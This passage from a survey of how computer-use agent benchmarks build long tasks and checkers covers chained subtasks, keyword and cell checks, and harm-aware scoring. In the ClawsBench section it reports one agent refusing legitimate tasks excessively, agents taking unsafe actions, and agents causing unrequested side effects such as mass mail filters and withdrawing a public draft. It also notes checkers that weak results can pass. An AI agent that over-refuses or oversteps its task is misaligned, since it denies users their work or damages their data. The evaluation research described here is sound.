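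Many developers skip this exploration. *OS-Helix* compares eleven recent pipelines and reports that only four, including itself and AutoPlay, inspect the specific environment or its files before choosing a task instruction. The other seven rely on general knowledge of the applications, and some also use a record of what earlier tasks covered.

### What explorers miss

An explorer is most likely to find functions that are a few clicks from the opening screen. Some functions appear only after a user has done something, such as selecting a range of cells or typing a search. The *OS-Helix* explorer can't type, so it will miss any function that requires typed text. A record of covered functions can steer an explorer away from familiar ones, but it can't list functions that nobody has found. The tutorials that *OS-Helix* supplies or a manual could fill some of these gaps.

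Screens also show little about why someone wants a job done. One AutoPlay task is to filter expenses from 1 to 15 September 2023 to evaluate "last quarter's spending", although two weeks are not a quarter. The purpose looks like an afterthought. The calendar task that combines a dentist appointment with cyan widgets has no apparent purpose. Both tasks are feasible, and a checker could score them, but they are not convincing examples of what people ask for.

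Some pipelines take the purposes of their tasks from sources other than exploration. Awadallah and colleagues give their task generator a description of an imagined user and a few human-written tasks. They also fill the simulated mailbox with the correspondence of one employee at a small IT firm, including project threads and matching calendar invitations. An explorer can find a plausible need in such a mailbox because the builders put one there, but it has much less to find in a folder of unrelated files. *OS-Helix* acknowledges that even a large collection of applications and files can't cover the private documents and personal settings on real computers.

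Exploration can also produce a set of tasks with too few infeasible ones. Real users sometimes ask for things that the software can't do, and a good agent should tell them so. About 10% of the tasks in OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, are infeasible. *OS-Helix* generates only achievable tasks, so its agents get little practice at recognising infeasible ones and often continue until they run out of steps. Excluding the infeasible tasks raises the agents' average success rate by up to 3 to 5 points. Awadallah and colleagues instead vary feasibility, among other properties, when they generate tasks for live websites.

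These gaps are a reason to start from a need and explore afterwards. OfficeBench took a similar approach, starting with jobs and then creating the files. OpenComputer, another recent pipeline, has its model propose goals before consulting the available checkers. A generator that starts this way is less likely to choose a task just because the relevant button was on the screen. It still has to inspect the environment before finalizing the wording, and either revise the task or add the missing files if the environment doesn't support it. That takes more work than writing tasks from a finished exploration, and nobody has yet compared the two orders on office software.

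## How are small subtasks made into one long task?

Pipelines build long tasks either top-down or bottom-up. In the top-down approach, a generator decides on the whole job and then divides it into parts, as HomerAgents does when it writes a description with up to five subtasks. Step-by-step chaining is bottom-up. An agent completes a series of small subtasks, and a model then describes them as a single request. Top-down tasks are more likely to have a purpose, but it isn't yet certain that an agent can finish them. With chaining, an agent has already done every part, but the parts may not add up to anything a person would ask for.

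### AgentSynth's chain of solved subtasks

AgentSynth, which Xie and colleagues first released in June 2025, builds long tasks by combining small subtasks. It divides the work among six agents, most of them based on GPT-4.1.

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Task proposer | Reads a description of an imagined user and a screenshot, then writes a first task that should take no more than five actions |
| Executor | Attempts the task in at most ten steps |
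| Verifier | Lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and judges whether the attempt succeeded and what percentage is complete |
| Reviser | After a partial success, rewrites the task to describe what the executor actually did |
| Follow-up proposer | Reads the earlier subtasks and the current screen, then writes the next small task |
| Summarizer | Turns a series of subtasks into one request |

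The middle four agents repeat their work until the chain has six subtasks. The summarizer then writes a request for the first subtask, another for the first two, and so on up to all six, which gives six levels of difficulty. The proposers are not allowed to write tasks that require a login or send an email, so the method as published leaves out a large part of office work.

Xie and colleagues call the underlying idea "information asymmetry". The executor deals with one small step at a time, and the next step is chosen only after the previous result is on the screen. The tested agent gets only the summary and has to work out all the steps itself.

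The generating side's second advantage is that the reviser can change the goal to fit what happened. In the chain about a college's graduation date, one subtask is to scroll the calendar back from March 2025 to June 2024, although the ceremony was in May. The executor probably ran out of steps and the reviser recorded how far it had got, whereas a tested agent that stopped a month short would fail.

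To test the idea, Xie and colleagues also had the model write long tasks all at once, and kept only those the executor could complete. The "hard" tasks written this way, which aimed for 20 to 30 actions, are the closest match in length to AgentSynth's level 3 tasks, which average 23 steps. The executor produced a complete solution for 11% of the hard tasks and 57% of the level 3 tasks. GPT-5.1, running in an agent program called Agent S3, then passed 48% of the remaining hard tasks but only 20% of the level 3 tasks.

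The chained method therefore yields far more tasks with a recorded solution, and the tasks are harder. Part of the difference in difficulty comes from selection, since discarding every task that the executor failed leaves the easy ones. Some level 3 tasks may also be hard because their summary leaves out a necessary detail. Such an omission can go unnoticed because none of the six agents attempts the summarized task from a fresh desktop.

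Human reviewers judged 91% of the tasks in a random sample of 100 instances feasible and realistic, and 90% coherent, meaning that each subtask followed logically from the ones before. The verifier agreed with the human judgment in 88% of cases. The reviewers also disagreed with one another at times, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

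Xie and colleagues also tried to fool the verifier. They altered successful runs slightly, for example by saving a file under almost the right name or in a similar-looking folder. The verifier accepted 12% of these near-misses and 94% of runs with harmless changes, such as a resized window. The 12% error rate matters for office work, where saving a file in the wrong folder is a common and serious mistake. A program that compared file paths would catch it every time.

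### What the falling scores can show

In the original tests, o4-mini passed 18% of tasks at level 1 and 4% at level 6. People passed 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks. The obvious reading is that longer tasks are harder because they offer more chances to fail, but the numbers don't fit the simplest version of that explanation. If a level 6 task consisted of six independent subtasks, each as hard as a level 1 task, o4-mini's expected pass rate would be

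0.18<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.000034

or about 0.003%. The reported rate is more than a thousand times higher.

The subtasks are evidently not independent trials of equal difficulty. An agent that can operate the calendar at all will probably manage several calendar subtasks in a row, so successes cluster in the same chains. Follow-up subtasks may also be easier than the first one, since the proposer has instructions to suggest something simpler after a failure. The tested agent also doesn't have to repeat every recorded step; for example, the level 6 version of the graduation task no longer mentions scrolling through the months.

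The verifier's mistakes could also matter at such low scores. Each level had 50 test tasks, so 4% means two passes. Most failed runs are presumably easier to recognise than a deliberate near-miss, but wrongly accepting two of them would produce the whole score.

Those results come from mid-2025 tests of models without any supporting agent program. Xie and colleagues later tested GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 on the same kind of tasks. The last column below is the level 1 rate raised to the power of the number of subtasks.

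| Level | Average steps | Average applications | GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 | Expected if subtasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 12 | 1.7 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 23 | 2.3 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 34 | 2.8 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 41 | 3.1 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 45 | 3.3 | 14% | 6% |

Up to level 3, the scores are close to what they would be if the subtasks were independent. After that they level off, although with 50 tasks per level a difference of a few points could be chance. One reason may be that tasks at the last levels are not much longer than those at the levels before. The third subtask adds 11 steps on average, while the sixth adds only four.

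As the tasks get longer from level to level, the number of applications also nearly triples, and the longest gap between reading a fact and using it grows from 2 steps to 18. We can't tell from the decline in scores which of these changes makes the tasks hard. GPT-5.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably score higher at every level.

### Following and needing

Subtasks can follow one another without being related. The two invented jobs below use the same three applications, and each has three subtasks.

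| Subtask | Merely in sequence | Each needs the last one's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excel | Enter a price of 400 for Room B in `rooms.xlsx` | Find the cheapest room in `rooms.xlsx` that seats 12 |
| 2. Calendar | Add a team meeting on 6 May at 14:00 | Add a team meeting on the first afternoon when that room is free |
| 3. Email | Remind Dana to submit her expenses | Tell Dana the room and date of the meeting |

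Three people could split the job in the middle column and do the parts in any order without talking to each other. In the right-hand column, the second person can't start until the first has chosen a room, and a wrong room leads to a wrong date and a wrong email.

A low pass rate doesn't show whether a job's subtasks were independent or each depended on the one before. Suppose a job has three subtasks and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, except that in the dependent job it always fails the subtasks that follow an error. It completes either job 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 51% of the time. Only the partial results differ, with the agent getting an average of 80% of the subtasks right in the independent job and about 65% in the dependent one.

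AgentSynth produces some chains whose subtasks depend on each other and others whose subtasks mainly share a topic. In the graduation chain, the agent can't create the calendar event until it has found the date. Another chain starts with a teenager who wants to confront a parent about fossil fuel investments. The agent finds an article, writes notes on greener alternatives and adds a quotation. It then enters "Fossil Fuels" with the value 200 and "Renewables" with the value 20 in a spreadsheet and starts a pivot table. Neither number comes from the earlier subtasks, and the sixth subtask largely repeats the fifth. AgentSynth instructs its follow-up proposer to make each task depend on the previous ones, but tasks that only shared a topic were apparently still accepted.

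The summarizer can also remove a dependence between subtasks. Its instructions require the summary to include "all the numbers and information used in the subtasks". In the graduation example it left out the date, so the agent still had to look it up. If the summarizer had followed the instructions, the request would have included 3 May and the web search would have been unnecessary. Mentioning Room B in the request would likewise remove the dependence in the meeting example in the right-hand column.

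The human rating of 90% coherence doesn't show how often subtasks really depend on earlier ones, because the raters judged whether each subtask followed logically. Adding a pivot table to a set of notes can pass that test even if the table doesn't depend on the notes. Ramrakhya and colleagues found that chained tasks made poor training material for phone agents, which is another reason for caution, though they used their own adaptation of the method.

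### Joining tasks that already exist

A chain can also be made from existing benchmark tasks. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks and kept the original checkers. Putting tasks end to end often breaks them, because one task may close a program that the next one needs or overwrite a file that an earlier task's checker will look for. The team therefore scored every pair of tasks in both orders, since a pair may work in only one.

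A search then assembled chains from compatible pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected those that couldn't plausibly belong to one person's session, which removed only 9 of 389. A last check covered the whole chain. If a chain of four tasks failed, the program dropped the final task and tried the remaining three.

The best of four agents completed 31% of the chains. GPT-5.5, one of the four, solves 78.7% of single tasks in OSWorld-Verified, according to *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a computer-use model from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab. If the tasks in each chain were independent, an agent with that success rate would complete about 50% of chains of these lengths. The comparison is rough because the test settings differ, but these chains seem harder than single-task results would predict, whereas AgentSynth's longest ones seem easier. One likely cause is that a later task can spoil the result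 of an earlier one, since every checker inspects the final state when an agent receives the whole chain at once.

ChainWorld treats two tasks as compatible if B remains possible after A. Each task still brings its own starting files, so B will rarely need anything that A produced. Keeping an earlier result intact is a real skill, but a different one from using that result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) criticises these chains as loosely connected, and its own tasks average 9.2 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. *Marathoner* (2026) has the loosest chains, joining five randomly chosen coding tasks to train agents to work for many hours. That may be a sensible way to train persistence, but it wouldn't make a convincing office job.

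### Starting from the dependencies

Other builders decide how the parts will depend on one another before they write the task. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 250 tools in subjects such as finance, travel and medical research. The tools are on 28 servers, which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software.

OpenAI's o4-mini reads the description of each tool's inputs and outputs and looks for chains in which one tool's output can serve as another's input. For example, a tool that calculates driving times can use the locations returned by a tool that finds national parks. Some chains run in a line, others have branches that an agent can follow in parallel, and some combine the two. When a task uses several servers, the model has instructions to favour links between servers.

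The model o4-mini writes a detailed task from these chains. It then scores the task out of ten for whether the available tools can solve it and whether anyone would want it done. A task needs at least 9 for solvability and at least 5 for usefulness. The model rewrites each surviving task as a conversational request that leaves out the tool names and steps but keeps any numbers the agent needs. After people inspected the results, 104 tasks remained, 48 of which use two or three servers.

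As in OdysseyBench, the tested agent sees only a general request, but here it already has the facts it needs to begin and must work out the order of the steps.

Even when one tool's output can serve as another's input, the finished task may not require the agent to use them in sequence. In one published example, a user wants a week of camping near Denver. The agent has to find suitable parks, pick the three with the shortest drives, and only then check their campsites and weather. In another, a user wants six kinds of information about a mutation found in melanoma, including recent papers, open trials and side effects of a drug. An agent could look up most of these in any order.

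An LLM judge, given the analysis of the chains, scored how well agents respected the dependencies. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.65 out of 1, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 0.22. The default judge was o4-mini, which had also found the chains. If it identified a dependency that didn't exist while writing a task, it could later mark down an agent that correctly ignored that dependency.

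*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependencies enforceable. It has seven simulated business environments, including finance, logistics and document work. A task consists of modules, each with required inputs, required outputs and a condition for completion. The modules form a directed graph without loops, in which an arrow from one module to another means the second needs something the first produces. Modules can also compete for the same limited resource. An update during the task can invalidate finished work, as would happen in the meeting example if the room closed for repairs after the agent had emailed Dana.

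The generator creates the graph, the starting data and the goal together, and a rule-based program then completes the task with the same tools that agents will use. This proves that a task designed from the top down is feasible, as AgentSynth does for tasks built up from subtasks. However, someone has to write the business rules for each environment.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,050 tasks. They measured each task's size by the amount of text that passed between the reference program and its tools, which ranged from 64,000 to a million tokens. The average share of local goals that agents met fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. Whole-task success could fall much further. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals but completed none of the tasks.

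Some of these failures come directly from dependence between subtasks. In the social media environment, agents sometimes ran a supplied script correctly and submitted its exact output, but the next operation rejected it, often because it didn't fit the current state of the campaign. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. But many agents stopped early. In 54% of the largest tasks where an agent submitted an unsuccessful final answer, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of its allowed tool calls left. Because the amount of work and the number of links grew together, the overall decline doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

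### Designing one hard job

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) reject length for its own sake. In April they released CUA-World-Long, a set of 200 tasks for 200 applications. They note in their guidelines that chaining hundreds of subtasks would probably make an agent fail but would not make a good task. As a rule of thumb, they consider a task inflated if it needs more than 250 words to describe. The OSWorld 2.0 team similarly says that difficulty should not come from repetition or from stringing subtasks together.

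The pipeline has seven stages and starts from what agents currently get wrong. A vision-language model does the scoring in the first stage, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries out the other six.

1. The model scores earlier runs in the application against checklists.
2. Claude Code reads the runs, looks for recurring weaknesses and designs a harder task around them.
3. It scores the candidates against eight guidelines, rejects any that repeat one operation many times, and refines the best.
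4. It writes the task description, the setup script and the checker.
5. It starts the application and confirms 12 points, including that all the data mentioned in the task exists and every required operation is possible.
6. It repeats the checks and saves screenshots and logs as evidence.
7. It audits each factual claim in the task's files against the data and outside sources, and stores the verified answers for the grader.

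People then check all 200 tasks and send faulty ones back for repair.

Aggarwal and colleagues give an example from 3D Slicer, a program for viewing medical scans. Agents had failed all 34 existing tasks. Many kept scrolling through the images looking for the ideal place to measure and never measured anything. In response, the pipeline generated a task in which agents must decide where to measure in several parts of the body. The task is difficult because it requires a judgment that is part of the real work. Adding more measurements of the same kind wouldn't have made it difficult in this way.

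Because this approach aims tasks at the weaknesses of particular agents, similar agents will get low scores, and those scores are a poor measure of how often they would fail at ordinary work. The best pass rate was 7.5% when runs were limited to 500 steps and $5. With up to 2,000 steps and no spending limit, GPT-5.4 reached 27.5%, so these limits accounted for a good part of the apparent difficulty.

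The fifth stage also confirms the required operations one by one, and no stage requires anyone to complete the whole job. AgentSynth has the reverse problem, because it records a solution for every subtask but has no plan for the whole task. The eight guidelines don't cover whether later steps need earlier results. They exclude the crudest chains, but a task could satisfy all eight and still consist of several difficult, separate jobs.

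### Saving each checked phase

To make the long tasks used to train *Qwen-CUA*, released in August 2026, the Qwen team and XLANG Lab first fill an environment with messages, earlier records and files. They then plan a workflow in phases that depend on one another, each with an end state that a program can check, and run the phases in order. When a phase passes its check, they save that state and start the next phase from it, a method they call "phase-state chaining".

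In the meeting example, the first phase would end with the chosen room recorded in a spreadsheet. After checking the choice, the builders would save the whole environment and start the calendar phase from that copy. If the calendar phase was faulty, they could repair and rerun it without choosing the room again, and they would know that a mistake in the first phase hadn't caused the fault. An agent can later train on the complete workflow from the original starting state. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) uses a related method, in which a generating agent carries out each segment of a command-line task before writing the next.

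A possible weakness of saved states is that each one records only one way of finishing a phase. If two rooms tie for cheapest and the saved copy contains Room B, the calendar phase might accept only dates when Room B is free. An agent that chose Room C in a complete run would fail for a legitimate choice. Testing the phases separately would not reveal this, since every test starts with Room B. The builders would need complete runs that take different routes, or a checker that works out the correct date from the room the agent chose.

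Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 2.5% for the earlier Qwen3.7. The improvement can't be credited to the phased workflows alone, because the team also collected human demonstrations and trained on many shorter tasks. In total, the training used about 40,000 tasks that a program could check.

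## How is success turned into something a program can check?

Benchmark builders turn a request into a list of conditions that the files, calendars and mailboxes must meet after a run, then write a program to check those conditions. This works well when the request has a definite result, such as a number in a spreadsheet, but poorly for judging the quality of a written report. The program will also miss damage elsewhere in the office unless the builders add checks for it.

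### Three ways to check a result

OdysseyBench uses the same three types of check as OfficeBench: exact matching, fuzzy matching and execution-based checks. In OfficeBench, Wang and colleagues chose among them mainly based on how much correct results could differ.

Exact matching compares the agent's output with a stored answer. In one task, the agent has to add Bob's final exam score of 98 to `final-exam.xlsx`. Wang and colleagues prepared a copy of the spreadsheet with a new row for Bob, and the checker compares the agent's file with that copy. Few wrong files could pass this test, but some correct ones might fail. If Bob is in the last row of the stored copy, an agent that inserts him in alphabetical order will fail, although the request doesn't mention the order.

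Fuzzy matching tests only selected features of the result. For example, the check for Bob's meeting looks only for the two times and the word "meeting". In another task, the agent must copy only the records of the user's own car into a new spreadsheet. The checker requires the word "Civic" and rejects any file containing "BMW".

Execution-based checks run a short piece of code, which is useful when many results would be correct. One task is to set up a meeting for Alice and Bob tomorrow when they are both free. There may be several free slots, so comparing the result with a single stored answer could reject a valid time. The code instead confirms that the meeting is in both calendars and doesn't overlap with anything else in either.

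Some of OfficeBench's published checks test very little. In one task, the agent must summarize a notification in a PDF. The listed check tests only whether a file called `notification.pdf` exists, so a blank page would pass. In another, the agent must randomly assign students to classes 1 to 5. The listed check tests whether one cell contains a number from 1 to 5, so an agent could put every student in class 1 and still pass. The OfficeBench paper shortens these listings to save space, so the full checks may be stricter.

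### The all-or-nothing rule

OdysseyBench counts a run as successful only if it meets every success criterion. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the run meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the result for a task with *n* criteria is

*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> × … × *v<sub>n</sub>*

A single zero makes the whole product zero. This strictness suits much office work, since an invitation with the right title but the wrong date is of little use.

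The rule also multiplies the checker's own mistakes. Suppose a task has five criteria and each check wrongly rejects correct work 3% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the share of correct runs that pass is

0.97<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.86

An agent that did every task perfectly would therefore score about 86% with five criteria and about 74% with ten. The loss is smaller if the mistakes tend to occur together, for example because several checks fail on the same unusual date format. With five criteria, the loss could range from 3 percentage points, if all the checks fail on the same runs, to 15, if no two do.

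Adding criteria makes it harder for a wrong result to pass, but only if they check something the existing ones don't. For example, ten checks on a spreadsheet's contents won't reveal that the agent emailed the file to the wrong person.

### HomerAgents' rules for success criteria

Wang and colleagues gave HomerAgents' task generator detailed rules for writing success criteria, and many of these rules also restrict what the tasks can be about.

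| Rule | Reason for it | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the checking functions in the supplied examples | An invented function would have no code behind it | Every result must be of a kind that an existing function can test |
| Check important cells, not a whole spreadsheet | There is no correct copy to compare with | The task needs a known value in a known place |
| Check a few keywords in a Word document, not long sentences | Agents express the same content in different words | The quality of the writing hardly counts |
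| Split keywords into separate pieces | A difference in punctuation shouldn't fail a run | The words can appear in any order |
| Put a meeting's location in its title | The calendar has no field for locations | The user has to ask for an unusual title |
| Have the agent write answers to questions in `answer.txt` | The checker knows where to look | Questions need answers that are easy to verify |

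Suppose Bob wants to hold Dana's salary review, the meeting in the earlier example, in Room B. In ordinary software, he would mention the room and an assistant would enter it as the location. The benchmark's calendar can't store a location separately, so the chat has to include an instruction to call the event "Salary review Dana Room B". The benchmark then tests whether the agent can find that instruction among several hundred messages.

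The rules require the same precision about file names, start times and the position of new values. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent given a vague task might choose a different file name or event title, and the checker would then reject reasonable work. They therefore have the user specify these details in advance. This makes the scoring fairer but removes some of the judgment from the job, since a manager who asks for a summary of last month's sales usually leaves the file name to the assistant.

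Wang and colleagues also discard any task whose criteria need a function outside the library. This filter tests whether their program can check the task, although they describe it as a test of whether the task is solvable. An agent may be able to write a tactful reply to a complaint, but a keyword function can't distinguish that reply from a rude one. Such tasks either drop out of the benchmark or stay in a reduced form, in which the reply only has to mention the order number and the refund.

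### What a keyword check and a cell check get wrong

A checker can err by accepting a wrong result or by rejecting a right one. The keyword check below is OfficeBench's test for Bob's meeting, and the cell check is the one for Dana's raise.

| Check | A wrong result it would accept | A right result it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's calendar file contains the start time, the end time and the word "meeting" | An event at the right time with the title "No meeting today" | An event at the right time with the title "Catch-up with the team" |
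| Cell (5, 2) of `data/salary.xlsx` contains 200000 | Dana's salary is correct, but the agent has changed everyone else's to 200000 too | The cell contains "200,000" and the checker compares the text literally |

HomerAgents' rules mostly address the right-hand column, correct results that fail. If the chat specifies the exact title, an agent has no reason to call the event "Catch-up with the team". The rules do much less about wrong results that pass, and splitting keywords makes these more likely. If the checker searches a calendar file for "Room" and "B" separately, the search for "B" always succeeds, because every file in this format begins with the word "BEGIN". Searching the whole file also can't confirm that the words and times belong to the same event.

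These weaknesses affect how to interpret an agent's failures. Wang and colleagues found that most errors in failed OdysseyBench runs involved creating or writing files, especially Word documents and spreadsheets. They suggest that agents struggle with workflows that need precise coordination. Strict checks may also contribute, because these tasks require a file name, a cell or a set of keywords to match.

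### Starting from the goal or from the checker

A task generator limited to existing checks tends to propose tasks that those checks can test. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by having the generator propose realistic goals before it considers how to check them. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, including office tools.

An AI agent writes and tests a separate inspection program for each application. Each program has an average of 17.7 commands that report on the application's state. It may read a saved file, query the application's database or use an interface such as the one LibreOffice provides for other programs. A spreadsheet command can therefore read a cell's actual value, even if the cell isn't visible on the screen.

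After the generator proposes a goal, the pipeline rejects it if it is too simple or if suitable starting files would be hard to create. Otherwise, it looks for commands that can check the result. If none exists but the application stores the necessary information, the agent adds a command. For example, if a goal involved a document's margins and no command reported margins, the agent could write one that did. In the same situation, HomerAgents would have to drop the task or check something else.

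Some goals still can't be checked in this way. In the diagramming program Draw.io, a command can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not show whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one such criterion and left them out of the benchmark. That is few compared with 1,000 finished tasks, but it doesn't mean that nearly all office work is checkable, because a model generating tasks for particular desktop programs may seldom produce one that depends on tact or persuasion.

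To test the checkers, Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 completed runs. The checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113 of them, compared with 95 for an LLM judge that used the same checklist and looked at screenshots. The LLM judge often missed mistakes that were tiny on the screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. All of these tasks were suitable for a program to check, so the result doesn't show which method would be better at grading an email's tone.

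The same experiment suggests that checking errors do less damage than the independence calculation implies. The programs' verdicts matched human ones on 97.3% of single criteria and 94% of whole tasks. A task has about seven criteria, so if errors were independent, the verdicts would match on every criterion in only about 83% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in a few tasks, and an error on one criterion makes no difference if the run has already failed another.

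In *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and wrote each task and its checker together. They built 34 simulated phone applications modelled on real consumer ones. Each application has fixed content, such as products or posts, and a database that records what the user changes. The task generator works from the content, a description of each page and the structure of the database, so it can request only items that exist, actions the application supports and results the checker can detect.

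The checker returns 1 or 0 based on the agent's final answer and the final state of the database. Of the benchmark's 120 tasks, 49 are judged on the answer and 71 on the database. One task, in a copy of the messaging app QQ, is to search for "Project Group" and mark it as a favourite. Its checker looks in the table of saved items for an entry of type "group" with the number 4. It doesn't test whether the agent used the search function, and the published rule would accept a run in which the agent also marked ten other groups as favourites.

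Claude Opus 4.8 passed 94.2% of these tasks, so the checker wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of that agent's runs. The pass rate doesn't show how many of the results the checker accepted were wrong.

PhoneWorld's method would suit simulated office applications with similar databases. A checker could confirm that the agent sent an email to Dana, moved a file to the right folder or accepted an invitation. The method would limit the benchmark to jobs whose results the database records clearly. OpenComputer can cover a wider range of goals, but its builders have to write new inspection code whenever a goal needs it.

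### Testing the checker before using it

When a model writes the checker, the checker may contain errors that nobody notices until agents pass or fail when they shouldn't. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the model supply tests for its own checker. Each task has an instruction, a checking function, a reference solution and three examples of failure. A program keeps the task only if the checker accepts the reference solution and rejects all three failures.

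Zhou and colleagues developed this method to train agents, and they used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write the tasks. To see what each part of the method contributed, they generated tasks for a simulated online shop using different combinations of parts. One author then inspected 50 runs for each combination.

| Parts supplied with the instruction | Share of tasks that survived filtering | Main remaining problem |
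|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 47.7% | Many impossible tasks |
| Checker and solution | 9.5% | Checkers that accept wrong results |
| Checker, solution and three failures | 5.2% | Instructions that leave out necessary details |

Requiring each task to have a reference solution that its checker accepts removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist. But it also increased the share of runs that passed without doing what the instruction asked, because a checker that accepts everything will always accept the reference solution. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated tasks have such a checker. All 50 pass the filter. If only 5% of the other 950 pass, about 48 of those remain, and tasks with useless checkers make up about half of the collection.

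Testing a checker on examples of failure shows whether it accepts everything, because such a checker would accept those too. With all the filters in place, the inspection found no run that had passed wrongly in a sample of 50, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The filters couldn't detect an incomplete instruction. One task was to return "one of my latest orders", without saying which. The reference solution passed because it returned the particular order that the checker looked for, but an agent that saw only the instruction would have to guess. OdysseyBench could have the same problem if the chat omits a detail.

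Training on the filtered tasks raised the small model's average success rate on four existing benchmarks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring first and judged its own runs, reached 12.9%. The new method differs in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much the better checkers contributed.

For the task about Dana's raise, the failures could be leaving her salary at 180000, entering 20000 as the new total, and giving the raise to the person in the next row. The cell check would correctly reject all three. It would wrongly accept a fourth example, in which Dana's salary is right but everyone else's has changed, and this would expose its weakness. The method therefore depends on which failures the model generates, and a model that left out side effects when writing the checker may leave them out here too.

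Wei and colleagues look for checking errors in real runs instead. For each application, a strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks. The checker and an LLM judge then grade the same final state, and the pipeline investigates every disagreement. If the checker is at fault, a model repairs it and runs it again. In a test on 450 tasks, this process traced 76 disagreements to the checker and repaired 68 of them. The checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The process will miss errors when the judge and the checker make the same mistake.

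### Unwanted side effects

All-or-nothing scoring gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing and one that sends confidential salaries to a customer. It may also give full marks to an agent that does harm while completing the task. For example, OfficeBench's check for a meeting between Alice and Bob requires that nothing overlap with the meeting, and an agent could satisfy that condition by deleting Alice's other appointments.

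Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) designed the scoring in *ClawsBench* to separate harm from failure. The benchmark has 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. Each service keeps its data in a database. The evaluator saves a copy before the run and compares it with the database afterwards, so it can detect a deleted email or a newly shared folder as well as the result the user wanted.

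On the 20 ordinary tasks, an agent scores between 0 and 1, and 0.8 or more counts as success. The other 24 tasks test safety and are scored from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that finishes the job without breaking a rule can get up to 1. Harmful actions that are hard to undo, such as forwarding confidential data, result in a negative score, but omissions don't.

The 0.8 threshold is less strict than OdysseyBench's rule. If a task had five equally weighted criteria, an agent could miss one and still succeed. With the 3% error rate from the earlier calculation, about 99% of correct runs would then pass instead of 86%. But a run with one real mistake would also pass, whichever criterion it affected. Li and colleagues found that most runs scored either 0 or at least 0.8, so the exact threshold probably made little difference.

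Li and colleagues tested six models in the same agent program, with instructions for each service and a set of general safety rules. The last column below shows the share of safety runs that were safe but unsuccessful.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe action on safety tasks | Safe completion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% | 29% |
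| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% | 51% |

GPT-5.4 took the fewest unsafe actions, but about half of its safety runs ended in neither outcome. Li and colleagues attribute its low rate of harm partly to excessive refusals. Without the instructions and safety rules, every model had an unsafe rate of 4% or less, and none completed more than 2% of the safety tasks. A low rate of harm therefore means little unless the agent also completes tasks. The differences among the top five models are uncertain because each rate comes from only 20 or 24 tasks with five runs each.

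The runs also included side effects. When asked for a one-time cleanup of a mailbox, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. When asked to restrict access to sensitive files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also withdrew a blog draft that its owner had shared publicly on purpose. A check of only the old emails or the sensitive files could have passed both runs.

Comparing the databases reveals what changed, but someone still has to decide which changes are harmful. A rule against every unexpected change would be too strict, since reading an email may mark it as read and editing a document updates its modification time. Li and colleagues instead write specific protections for each task, but these could miss damage that nobody anticipated. Because omissions don't lower the score below zero, an agent that fails to pass on an urgent warning gets the same score as one that had nothing to report.

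HomerAgents could adopt part of this approach fairly easily. OdysseyBench already saves the entire file system after a run, and the starting files are available to compare against it. For Dana's raise, the checker could require cell (5, 2) to contain 200000 and every other cell to be unchanged. It could also confirm that Bob's calendar has exactly one new event and still has all the old ones. Checking only selected cells was meant to avoid needing a correct copy of the finished spreadsheet, and these checks don't need one either.

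### Prose and partial credit

The programs described so far can confirm that a report exists and mentions certain names and figures, but they can't check whether it is well written. A summary that says profits rose may contain the same keywords as one that says they fell, and a confusing report can include every required number.

One alternative is a rubric, a list of requirements that an LLM judge grades separately. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to OdysseyBench, uses rubrics for 200 long tasks on live websites. Programs to check these tasks would have been difficult to write, and asking a judge for one verdict on a whole run worked poorly because the runs are long.

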